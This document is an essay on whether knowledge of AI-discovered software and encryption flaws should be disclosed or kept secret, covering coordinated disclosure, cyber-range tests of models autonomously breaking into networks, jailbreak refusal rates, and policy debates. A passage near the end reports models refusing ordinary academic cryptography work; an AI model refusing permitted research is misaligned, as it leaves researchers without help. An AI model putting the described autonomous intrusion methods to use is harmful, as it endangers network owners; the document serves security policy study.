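# Openness and secrecy in managing the cybersecurity risks of AI

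## Security flaws, disclosure and what AI has changed

Much knowledge about computer security is dual-use. Someone who learns where a program fails can repair it or break into it. In 2026 AI models began to produce such knowledge faster than people can act on it, and researchers, companies and governments disagree about who should have it. Some want to discuss it openly. Others want to keep the most dangerous parts secret for national security, or to give defenders the knowledge first. All of them start from practices that security researchers developed for ordinary software flaws, long before AI began finding them.

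### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Suppose two volunteers maintain a free library, a reusable piece of code, that unpacks compressed files. A router maker builds the library into its routers and forgets about it. Each compressed file begins with a number giving the length of its contents. The library sets aside that much memory and copies in whatever follows, without checking that the number is correct. Anyone who sends a file that understates this length can therefore write data past the end of the reserved memory, over whatever the program keeps next to it. This is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system should forbid.

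A researcher finds the flaw on day 0. So far she has only a file that crashes the program. To take over a router, she would have to choose the overflowing data so that the router runs her commands, which takes more work and is sometimes impossible. A working method or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability is called an exploit. Until the volunteers have a fix, the flaw is a zero-day, a vulnerability that its maker cannot yet repair, usually because they don't know about it.

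She could publish at once, sell what she knows, or keep quiet. She could also write privately to the volunteers and publish only after a fix is released or a set deadline passes. This is called coordinated disclosure, and the agreed period of silence is called an embargo. The volunteers reproduce the crash, add the missing check and release a corrected library on day 40.

Router owners are no safer on day 40, because the router maker still has to notice the new version of the library, build it into its own software, test the result and send out an update, which the owners then have to install. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws, called the first part of this delay, when the library has a fix but the products that depend on it do not, the "upstream patch gap".

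### The 90-day rule

If an embargo had no end, a maker could leave the flaw unfixed for years while anyone else who found it exploited it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the company's programme of early access for defenders, describes the deadline the software industry settled on. Researchers publish after 90 days or, if a patch appears sooner, about 45 days after the patch, which gives users time to install it. In the invented case, the researcher would publish on about day 85. If the volunteers had never answered, she would have published on day 90 with the flaw still unfixed. If they had fixed it on day 80, she would have published on about day 125.

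Deadlines vary between organisations. Project Zero's 2020 policy was to publish on day 90 no matter when the fix came. Willis (2021) announced a change to "90+30": if the maker repairs the flaw within 90 days, the team publishes the technical details 30 days after the repair (day 70 in the example), so that users have time to update. In 2025 the team added an early notice. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the maker, the product and the date on which the 90 days run out, but no technical details. Both the router maker and an attacker would then know to watch for a new version of the library. Willis (2025) expected some extra attention to unfixed bugs, but judged the notice to be "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". That judgement depends on the flaw still being hard to find once someone knows where to look, and AI models make the search easier.

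Anthropic is shortening its deadlines for disclosing flaws that its Claude models find. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* keeps the 90-day deadline until 1 January 2027. For reports made from that date, the company will aim to share details after 30 days for the two most serious grades of flaw and 45 days for the rest, or when a patch comes out, if that is sooner. The target is 7 days for a flaw that attackers are already using. Full technical details would generally follow 30 days after the patch.

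Maintainers face these shorter deadlines when they are already behind. Anthropic's account of an early bug report to Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, helps explain why. One researcher confirmed the flaw on a separate virtual machine, two colleagues confirmed it again, and the team filed a report with a proposed patch. In that time, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, about one in eight. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because many reports were recent and some of the 3,225 sent straight to maintainers without outside vetting will be false alarms, but the gap between reports and patches is still wide. Anthropic promises to pace its reports to what maintainers can handle, though this leaves the remaining flaws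 in place for longer, with fewer people aware of them.

Large organisations with paid staff are coping better. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that major providers now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

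### Why encryption is different

Coordinated disclosure assumes that a fix is possible and that someone can ship it. This is only partly true of encryption, because an encryption product combines a mathematical method for scrambling messages or signing documents with the code that carries it out.

Flaws in the code resemble the missing length check. Anthropic described one in wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices. The company's model Claude Mythos Preview built an exploit for forging certificates, the digital documents a browser uses to recognise a bank's real website. A fake site could then have looked genuine. The maintainers corrected the code and left the underlying signature mathematics, which was sound, unchanged.

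Cryptanalysis, the study of how to break encryption and digital signatures, sometimes finds a way to recover a key or forge a signature far faster than an algorithm's designers thought possible. Every program that uses the algorithm is then weak, however carefully it was written. A weakness in the mathematics can't be patched, so the algorithm has to be replaced. Cryptographers must agree on a new one, standards bodies must specify it, and software makers must add it to their programs. Both ends of a connection must use the same algorithm, so neither can drop the old one until the other has the new one. Some copies of the old algorithm are in cars, bank cards and factory controllers that nobody can update remotely.

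SHA-1, a method for condensing a file into a short fingerprint for signing, shows how slow replacement can be. Researchers published an attack in 2005 showing that it was weaker than designed. The main browsers stopped trusting certificates that relied on it in early 2017, and the US standards agency has given federal bodies until the end of 2030 to finish removing it. The current move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of encryption and signature standards designed to resist quantum computers, is a larger replacement.

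Someone can record encrypted traffic today and read it once a method of breaking the encryption exists, so a new algorithm protects only the messages that people send after adopting it. Devices also check a digital signature before they install an update, so a broken signature method can make it unsafe to deliver the repair through an update.

A 90-day disclosure deadline makes little sense for a serious weakness of this kind, since hardly anyone could switch algorithms in that time. But an embargo long enough for everyone to switch might last a decade or more, and a mathematician elsewhere could find the same weakness before it ends.

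### Three kinds of information

People who argue about openness often have different kinds of information in mind. Some mean a particular flaw, like the missing length check. Others mean the models and methods that find flaws, and still others mean general facts about what models can do and what attackers are doing. Someone can consistently want secrecy for one of these and publicity for another.

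There is a good case for keeping a particular software flaw secret temporarily, because the reason for secrecy fades as users install the fix. Anthropic's public ledger of flaws hides where a flaw is during the embargo, but still lets outsiders hold the company to what it recorded. Before telling the maintainer, Anthropic publishes only a date and a hash, a string of characters computed from the details of the finding. Nobody can practically work out the flaw from the hash. When the disclosure window closes, the ledger shows the project's name and the type of bug, and anyone can recompute the hash from the published details to check that they match.

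Setting a publication date is harder for models and methods than for individual flaws. A patch removes one flaw, but the model that found it can still look for others in any program its user chooses. A fixed publication date would therefore do little to make the model safer to share. A company that runs a model on its own computers can instead vary what each user gets. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that used jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) to seek forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk. This kind of secrecy varies by user and has no end date. It is also incomplete, since about one in twelve requests in that test still got through.

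The case for publishing facts about the general situation is usually much stronger. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September and that none of the weaknesses involved were new. Attackers learn little from that announcement, but it may be very useful to a hospital deciding whether to pay for faster updates.

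The categories overlap in some cases. A full record of how a model broke into a network is both a fact about the model's ability and a method others can copy. The weakness of a particular algorithm is also a fact, but knowing about it helps a cryptanalyst decide where to look for an attack.

### What AI models could do by December 2026

The most striking recent result of this kind comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures their hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must break into by itself in many linked steps. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended range with a route in that the designers had planted. Zero Energy is a harder range with no planted route, and it imitates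 the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes the aim as testing whether models can find and use an attack path in a network whose design had been through a security review.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. The newest model was also the cheapest to use:

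| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The times come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest run, which cost about $50. Twelve runs is a small sample, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve about one time in twenty. The runs also all took place on one network. Still, the institute had spent five months building the range and expected it to last well beyond its first use.

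How the models got in may matter more than the score. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen on its ranges before. This bears on OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, which OpenAI says a model can reach either by producing working zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world systems without human help, or by devising and carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The institute considers its results to support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold, particularly because of the novel attack.

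The test conditions favored the models in several ways. The institute had switched off their safeguards against misuse, so the result does not show what a member of the public could get from them. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but nobody was watching for intruders and responding. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after first breaking in. The range was also smaller than most company networks, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to explore. The institute nevertheless calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because passing one test does not show the limit of what a model can do.

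The absence of defenders is probably the largest of these allowances. Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, also tested GPT-6 Astra. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100% on individual tasks in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its ability to avoid detection barely improved, with a score of 52% against 51% for the older model. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which seems to conflict with the institute's result. The different targets, the head start and the absence of defenders could each explain part of the difference. For the next version of Zero Energy, the institute plans to test two starting points separately, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside it.

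## The case for open discussion

### From Kerckhoffs to full disclosure

Cryptographers argued against secret designs long before computers. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist who wrote about military ciphers, wrote that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works, so long as the key stays secret. CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a post on a Princeton University blog about technology policy, gives two reasons for preferring a secret key to a secret design. People can use different keys in different places and change them often, so losing one does limited damage, while a design is hard to vary. And if a computer picks the key at random, it's possible to calculate how many guesses an attacker would need, but not how long an attacker would take to work out a hidden design.

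Kerckhoffs's principle is about which secrets a designer can safely rely on, and it doesn't rule out secrecy. An army moving troops by ship, for example, still has to hide the route, because encryption can't protect the ship itself. Programmers later extended the principle to software in general with the slogan "no security through obscurity", but this broader claim doesn't follow from the one about ciphers.

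In the 1990s the full-disclosure movement acted on the bigger claim by publishing every detail of the flaws its members found. In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and probably the movement's best-known defender, explained how this practice developed. Researchers had first written privately to software companies, which ignored them and sometimes threatened to sue. Researchers then announced that a flaw existed but held back the details, and companies called the flaw "theoretical" until somebody used it to break in. In Schneier's account, companies started fixing flaws only once researchers published the full details.

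Software companies objected to researchers publishing the details of security flaws. In 2001 Scott Culp, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy" and argued that everyone would be safer if researchers kept the details to themselves. Schneier (2001) answered him in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*. Coordinated disclosure was the compromise. The researcher tells the maker about a flaw before publishing it, and the threat of publication provides most of the pressure to fix the flaw that publication itself used to provide.

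### How openness improves security

The argument that disclosure pressures companies to fix flaws is economic. A flaw in a router costs the router's owner much more than it costs the manufacturer, so the manufacturer has little reason to pay for a fix, but bad publicity does hurt the manufacturer. Schneier wrote in 2006 that only full disclosure forces companies to act. *"Faux" Disclosure* (2006), a post on Shostack + Friends Blog, countered that the threat of disclosure, and of its effect on customers, makes them act. Schneier's own essay nearly agrees, but adds that the threat works only while full disclosure remains a real possibility. An embargo with no end date would remove that possibility.

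The argument that public embarrassment gets flaws fixed applies to companies that could fix their flaws but would rather not. It applies poorly to the volunteer developers who now receive more AI-generated bug reports than they can handle, because embarrassing them doesn't give them more time. Embarrassment may still work on companies that build the volunteers' code into products and are slow to adopt fixes.

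Publication also gets more people to check a system for weaknesses. Peter Swire, a law professor and former chief counsellor for privacy in the Clinton administration, made this point in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001). He argued that outside experts will often know a system's weaknesses better than its owner, which may be a small business with no security expertise. Governments miss weaknesses too. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device for which government agencies would hold spare keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious vulnerability in it, as Castro (2026) recalls in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*. Companies and researchers were already opposing the plan, and the administration eventually dropped it.

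Open discussion also helps organisations decide how to spend money on defence. A hospital that can afford either new routers or more staff to install updates can't choose sensibly if every flaw in its routers is confidential. Schneier wants this information for choosing between products and putting pressure on sellers. Swire calls the underlying problem an "information asymmetry", in which a programmer knows far more about a program than its buyer does and may skip reasonable precautions, believing that customers won't notice.

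New defenders learn from published attacks as well. Schneier (2008) wrote *Boston Court's Meddling With "Full Disclosure" Is Unwelcome* in response to a court order that stopped students from presenting flaws in the Boston transit system's fare cards. He wrote that publishing attacks responsibly is "how we learn about security, and how we improve future security." He also observed that the transit authority, locksmiths and voting machine makers each had a good reason to be treated as the one exception. If courts accepted all of these reasons, researchers would have little left to study.

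Trust matters most for encryption. Nobody has proved that the common encryption methods are unbreakable, so cryptographers judge them by the record of failed attacks. Swire gives the example of RSA, a public method whose reputation rests on decades of failed attempts to break it. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, states the general principle that confidence should come from surviving rigorous scrutiny, not from the mere absence of attacks. If all the attempts are secret, an outsider can't tell whether nobody could break an algorithm, nobody tried, or somebody broke it and kept quiet.

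AI could make this record much more informative. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its Claude Mythos model had produced. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) describes them as an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme, and an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis". The world is still choosing replacements for its older algorithms, and a weak candidate is easier to replace before billions of devices depend on it. Green added the condition that AI doesn't end up breaking all the hard problems cryptographers have. If it did, public scrutiny would still reveal the candidates' weaknesses, but there would be nothing left to switch to.

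### Swire's model

Soldiers have their own slogan about secrecy, "loose lips sink ships", and it contradicts the programmers' one. Swire (2004), in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, told a mailing list of full-disclosure enthusiasts that both clichés are often wrong. The paper he was announcing was an attempt to say when. According to the summary in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire considers two effects of any disclosure. One is how much it helps attackers, by pointing out something they would otherwise have missed. The other is how much it helps defenders, by showing them how to fix the problem or by alerting more of them to it. Combining the two gives four cases:

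| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

Secrecy is the better policy in the military case, and openness is better in the open-source case. When disclosure would help both attackers and defenders a lot, the model is useful only for identifying what to weigh.

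Most of Swire's work explains why so much of computer security belongs on the open-source side. His 2001 draft gives the example of a leaf-covered pit with a sharpened stake at the bottom. The pit may well stop the first trespasser, but it won't stop someone who saw that person fall in or read about it afterwards. Hidden defences get weaker when attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share what they learn. An army that storms a walled city loses soldiers in each attempt, whereas someone attacking a copy of a program at home can fail ten thousand times, lose almost nothing and then post the one method that worked. Firewalls, mass-market software and encryption algorithms all face attacks of this kind.

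By the same reasoning, passwords, keys and the details of surveillance should stay secret. An intruder who walks past a hidden camera, for example, learns nothing about it. Secrecy also suits an army, which can check who its own people are and order them to change their defences, whereas a software maker with millions of unknown customers can do neither. Swire expected that if a software maker tried to tell only trusted technicians about a flaw, the secret would leak because so many people would need to know. He concluded that security clearances, the military's usual tool, are generally wrong for civilian computer security, and he cited repeated studies finding that US agencies classify far more than they need to.

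Secrecy is also useful when defenders have nothing to gain from knowing. In a footnote, Swire imagined mathematicians learning to factor very large numbers, which would break RSA. Attackers would then be ahead, no strong algorithm would be available, and secrecy would become more important. The situation in December 2026 is uncomfortably close to this, except that defenders now have post-quantum standards to move to, so it helps them to learn that an old algorithm is weak. The details of how to break it add little for a bank that will replace it anyway, but they could matter a great deal to the cryptographers who have to check that the replacement doesn't share the weakness.

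Adam Shostack, a security specialist, liked Swire's model but doubted that anyone could apply it reliably. In *Swire on Disclosure*, Shostack (2004) pointed out that the model depends on estimating how much attackers learn, and that people who underestimate this make bad decisions because they assume "that'll take them weeks to figure out." Swire agreed that the estimate is often hard to make. It is harder now because most people's sense of how long it takes to work out an attack comes from watching humans rather than AI do it.

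### Applying the test to a flaw and to a method

Attackers can download the free library for unpacking compressed files and test it as often as they like, so keeping quiet about its missing length check protects users only until someone else finds the flaw. Withholding source code has made flaws harder to find, but Schneier expects AI models to find them soon from a copy of the finished product alone. Secrecy would then protect the router maker's own software no better than it protects the library.

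Publishing a flaw before a fix exists gives router owners little more than a warning. The case for publishing is stronger once the volunteers release the corrected library, because they have no list of the companies that use it, can't order anyone to install the new version, and have no way to reach every user without also reaching attackers. Swire favours disclosure under these conditions. Under his test, the flaw should stay secret until the patch is released and be published soon afterwards, which is roughly what coordinated disclosure already does.

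The answer would be different if the same mistake were in a program that a bank wrote for itself and runs only on its own computers. *Security & Obscurity* (Aitel, 2004) records an exchange in which Dave Aitel, the founder of a company that sells attack tools, objected to Swire that an attacker can run any program as many times as necessary. Swire answered that this isn't true of software on someone else's system. The bank can correct the mistake itself, and strangers have no copy to practise on. Publishing the mistake would still teach other programmers something, but the bank's customers lose little if the bank keeps it secret.

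It is harder to decide whether to publish an AI method for finding flaws. Suppose a company discovers that a certain combination of instructions and testing tools lets its model find missing length checks in almost any library. Attackers would gain a lot from learning the method, because it works on thousands of programs. Secrecy should also protect the method better than it protects a flaw in a public library, because attackers can't examine the method by trial and error while it runs only on the company's computers. But defenders would gain a lot from publication too, since every maintainer could run the method before releasing new code.

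This is the information-sharing case in Swire's model, where the answer depends on the particular method. If the method requires an unreleased AI model, the company may be able to share it with maintainers and keep it from most attackers. If it requires only an AI model that anyone can download and a few days of tinkering, capable attackers will probably work it out, and secrecy will mostly keep it from overworked volunteers.

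### The arguments of December 2026

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects US government ones, began to consider new rules after AI companies found weaknesses in encryption now in use. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reported that the rules might require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and limit commercial users' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in algorithms. Between 4 and 8 December, three authors argued against slowing or restricting such research.

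Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports caution about publishing discoveries. She welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, and calls responsible disclosure essential when people need time to assess a weakness and respond to it. But she thinks slowing research is a mistake, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses independently, which gives her argument some support, although two American companies with similar models are weak evidence of what a foreign agency could do. Goldwasser also co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in the field.

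Her distinction is easier to apply to a mathematician, who can keep working and delay a paper, than to an AI model. Keeping AI-assisted research open means letting many people use models that are good at cryptanalysis, and a careful publication policy at one university doesn't affect a user elsewhere who doesn't intend to publish. Someone who accepts the distinction still has to decide who gets to use the model.

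Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that limiting who can look for weaknesses would leave consumers, companies and the government more exposed, since the weaknesses would still be there. Besides the Clipper Chip, he cites Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard method for generating the random numbers that keys depend on. Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 exposed secret NSA efforts to undermine encryption, including by influencing this standard, and the US standards agency later withdrew it. The government did not stop people from doing research in either episode, so the two cases are weak evidence of the harm such a restriction would do. They are more useful for judging whether to trust the NSA to decide who may look for weaknesses, because an agency that reads other people's messages benefits when encryption is weak.

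Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, is the angriest of the three and the most specific about harm. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026), he grants that the safety concerns are legitimate but argues that restrictions would first hurt the work of fixing weaknesses. Engineers must understand the new weaknesses, find the affected systems, compare alternatives and design replacements, and AI models could help with all of these tasks. He suspects that companies like Google and Oracle would negotiate exceptions, while start-ups and independent researchers would get none.

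He predicts slower damage to universities. At first, some professors would complain about going back to pen and paper, and nobody outside the field would care. Later, some American cryptographers would leave for Europe and others for AI companies, where their work would be secret in practice, and talented foreign students would choose other countries. He fears that independent research in cryptography could eventually end, an outcome the NSA has wanted at various points over half a century.

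Most of this is forecast, but some of it had already begun. Colleagues told Grubbs that models were refusing ordinary academic work they would have helped with weeks earlier. While he was writing, Anthropic barred all its customers, including security professionals it had verified, from using Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used encryption. The company conceded that its safeguards might also block legitimate work, such as designing new cryptography or research in number theory. It expected them to affect fewer than six in 100,000 sessions on its Opus models. Because cryptographers are a tiny share of Anthropic's users, those sessions could still include much of their work.

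### Accepting a delay

Hardly any of these writers want people to publish an attack the day they find it. Schneier says giving makers a head start before publication is a good idea and normal procedure. Swire thought waiting for a patch was often right, because in practice news of an attack spreads among attackers more slowly than the slogan implies. Castro asks for open research with responsible disclosure, and Goldwasser asks for care with any discovery that threatens systems in use. Grubbs's essay addresses limits on using AI for research, not withholding the details of one attack.

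A delay in publication weakens the case for openness more when nobody can say when it will end. Schneier's version of the compromise needs a credible threat of publication. With a broken encryption algorithm, the threat is hard to believe because publishing before people have switched would hurt users far more than any manufacturer. Pressure to replace the algorithm then has to come from something else, such as a public warning that doesn't reveal how to break it.

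### What publication teaches attackers

The obvious objection to open discussion is that criminals can use what is published. Granick (2004) noted calls to restrict the publication of vulnerabilities so that fewer people would have the means to attack. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on flaws that researchers had fully disclosed with attacks on flaws they had partially disclosed, and found that full disclosure made attacks spread faster and further.

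Schneier doesn't deny that openness carries risks, but he argues that secrecy provides less safety than it seems to, because attackers are good at finding secret flaws and companies neglect them. In eWeek's *To Tell or Not to Tell*, he compared the situation to learning that a stranger has found a way into your home. Most people would want to silence the stranger first, but the house would still be just as easy to enter. He said that people "confuse vulnerability information with the vulnerability itself."

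The strength of this reply depends on how much attackers already know. Swire had suggested that open-source advocates implicitly assume attackers know everything, much as some economists assume that share prices reflect all information. Shostack thought the advocates needed only the weaker assumption that attackers know enough for their purposes. He admitted that it's hard to tell whether they do, because outsiders can't see how well the underground market in flaws works.

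AI affects both sides of this dispute. Swire's interviews with security experts in 2001 suggested that many attackers were "script kiddies", who followed someone else's instructions and got stuck if, say, step 23 failed. Obscurity gave some practical protection against them. An AI agent can often fix the failed step, so a published attack is now useful to many more people. But the same agent might also have found the flaw without the publication, in which case keeping it secret wouldn't have protected anyone for long. Schneier's reply is therefore strongest for flaws that a model can find about as easily as it can exploit, and weakest for flaws that are very hard to find but easy to exploit once described.

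## The case for secrecy

### What an official would argue

People who want secrecy for national security reasons mostly have in mind the weaknesses that are very hard to find, easy to exploit once someone describes them, and slow to repair. Suppose an American company's AI model finds a practical way to break the method that most websites use to agree on a secret key with a visitor's browser. The company tells the NSA, and an official there has to recommend whether to tell anyone else.

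An advocate of secrecy would probably first point out that replacing the vulnerable algorithm everywhere will take years. Publishing the attack would therefore help attackers on the first day and most defenders only much later.

The delay is more harmful when adversaries record encrypted traffic to decrypt later. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, described the problem with a simple inequality. Suppose messages must stay confidential for x years, replacing the algorithm takes y years, and an adversary will be able to break it in z years. If x + y is greater than z, the adversary will read some messages while they still need to be confidential.

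Suppose messages stay sensitive for ten years (x), everyone switches to new encryption at the end of the sixth year (y), and the adversary records everything. If the attack stays secret for z years, x + y − z years of sensitive traffic are exposed. If the company publishes the attack today, the adversary can read ten years of old messages and six years of new ones, or sixteen years' worth. If the attack stays secret for six years, the total falls to ten, because the oldest six years of messages are no longer sensitive. Each extra year of secrecy protects a year's worth of messages, but so does finishing the switch a year sooner. Secrecy could therefore expose as much traffic as it protects if it leaves banks and browser makers with no reason to hurry.

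The official would worry even more about others learning how the model found the weakness. Once people replaced the algorithm, a foreign intelligence service that had learned the attack could no longer use it, at least against new messages. But if the service had learned how to get such attacks out of a model, it could start looking for weaknesses in the replacement.

Rival states have good reason to try to steal both, and an openly circulated draft would make theft unnecessary. Grubbs recounts, with open disbelief, that the NSA said it works with AI companies to protect their research and staff from foreign espionage, and denied wanting to slow technology down.

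Alarm can also do harm, even when nobody publishes the attack. People who hear that encryption is broken may move their money or rush to adopt a flawed replacement. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI's Altman says US government to oversee cryptography*, reported that the Ethereum Foundation, which oversees the technology behind a large cryptocurrency, had advised users of one platform to withdraw their funds because of a security alert. The advice may well have been prudent, but users would have had the same trouble if the alarm had been false.

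Finally, intelligence agencies lose sources when someone fixes a weakness they exploit. In 1927 British ministers read decoded Soviet telegrams aloud in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. The Soviet government switched to one-time pads, a kind of cipher that is unbreakable when used correctly, and British codebreakers lost most of its diplomatic traffic. Such losses matter, but they were easier to avoid in 1927, when Britain could leave a Soviet cipher weak without endangering its own telegrams. Foreign ministries and American hospitals now often depend on the same public algorithms, so an agency that preserves a weakness in one of those algorithms leaves its own citizens exposed.

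### The NSA and the academics

Governments once had little need to make these arguments, because almost everyone who could break a serious cipher worked for a government. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that others could monitor. Researchers at MIT followed with the RSA encryption system a year later.

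In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who said he was writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society for engineers that its members might break arms export rules by publishing or presenting cryptographic research. Hellman still spoke at the society's conference that October. On the advice of Stanford's lawyers, he presented his students' papers for them. In 1978, at the NSA's request, the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device that George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, had tried to patent. It lifted the order within months after protests. According to *Data Privacy*, a Reason magazine article sympathetic to the researchers, the NSA also wanted a larger say in government funding of cryptographic research and the power to classify any results. The agency reasoned that it could not do its job without tight control over communications security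 outside the government.

Bobby Inman, the admiral who then ran the NSA, took the unusual step of arguing its case in public. In *The NSA Perspective on Telecommunications Protection in the Nongovernmental Sector*, Inman (1979) warned that unrestrained public discussion of codes could seriously damage the government's ability to intercept foreign communications. He feared that academics would repeat some of the agency's codebreaking successes and publish them, and that foreign governments would then improve their ciphers.

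At the NSA's request, an association of American universities set up a study group, which in 1981 recommended voluntary review. An author would send a manuscript to the agency before publishing it. The agency would promptly say whether it wanted anything changed or left out, and explain why as far as it could. An author who disagreed could take the matter to an advisory committee that included people from outside the agency. Nobody had to submit a paper or accept the agency's requests. Davida, a member of the group, dissented and opposed any restraint on research outside the government.

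By January 1982 Inman was deputy director of the CIA and wanted scientists in other fields to accept review as well. He told a scientific meeting to expect a "tidal wave" of public outrage and restrictive laws if scientists refused, according to a newspaper report that Gilmore (1994) posted to a mailing list as *Twelve year flashback to Admiral Bobby Inman*. Congress passed no such laws. In 1985 President Reagan directed that fundamental research stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government classify whatever it needed to keep secret.

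Some cryptographers did send their papers to the NSA, which seldom asked for changes, and the practice gradually died out. Its best-known failure came in 1989, when Xerox submitted a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose work Hellman had presented in 1977. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish, and Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. A reviewer passed a copy to John Gilmore, the programmer who reposted the report on Inman, and Gilmore put the paper on the internet.

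Inman was probably right that open research would help foreign governments encrypt their messages better, although outsiders can't measure what the NSA lost. The same research also made online banking and shopping possible, benefits that hardly anyone could have taken into account in 1981. Voluntary review at least required little effort, because it applied to a small field whose members wrote papers and mostly wanted to stay on good terms with the agency.

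### Bostrom's information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced more general terms in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of his many categories matter most here. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details, such as the idea that splitting atoms could make a bomb. An attention hazard comes from pointing out which known information is especially useful to an attacker, who would otherwise have far too many possibilities to investigate.

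These categories explain why an official might want to hide more than the working attack. The attack is a data hazard, but the news that a particular family of algorithms is weak is an idea hazard, because it suggests where to search. Anthropic and OpenAI named no algorithms when they announced their findings in December 2026. Grubbs notes that within two days the *New York Times* had identified an area of concern: elliptic-curve cryptography, a family of algorithms that many websites and messaging services use.

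Bostrom also warned that clumsy suppression can backfire, because an adversary who notices it will infer that the hidden idea is valuable. If a government asks several companies at once to stop one kind of research and the request leaks, the leak signals to adversaries that the research is valuable. His paper catalogues risks and doesn't recommend secrecy in general. Ignorance also causes harm, and he offered no formula for comparing that harm with the harm knowledge can cause.

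### Shevlane and Dafoe's factors

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) tried to work out what determines whether publishing a piece of research would help people misuse it more than it would help others prevent the misuse. They deliberately left out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth, so research that their framework counts against publishing might still be worth publishing.

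For attackers, Shevlane and Dafoe began with what they called counterfactual possession, meaning whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway. Attackers might discover it themselves, hear it from one another, or read it in someone else's paper. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that this last possibility does not justify a researcher in publishing. If all researchers reason that a rival will publish soon, they will all publish, so each should ask what rule would be best for the whole field.

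The risk of publishing also depends on whether attackers can use what they read. A paper may contain everything needed for an attack, or it may be useless without expensive equipment and further expertise. Some defensive work can also help attackers, since the design of a detector can show them how to avoid it. Publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Experts gain most from the insight, less skilled attackers from the code, and people without much money from a trained model.

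Defenders may also have the knowledge already, or be unable to use it. Shevlane and Dafoe added three other factors that affect how much publication helps defenders: how many more people will work on a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how difficult it is to spread. A website's owner can fix it for every user at once, but a solution that millions of people must each adopt spreads much more slowly, particularly if they have to replace hardware.

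Most of these factors favour disclosure for ordinary software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Flaws are also plentiful and easier to discover than new scientific findings, so attackers may well have found the same one already.

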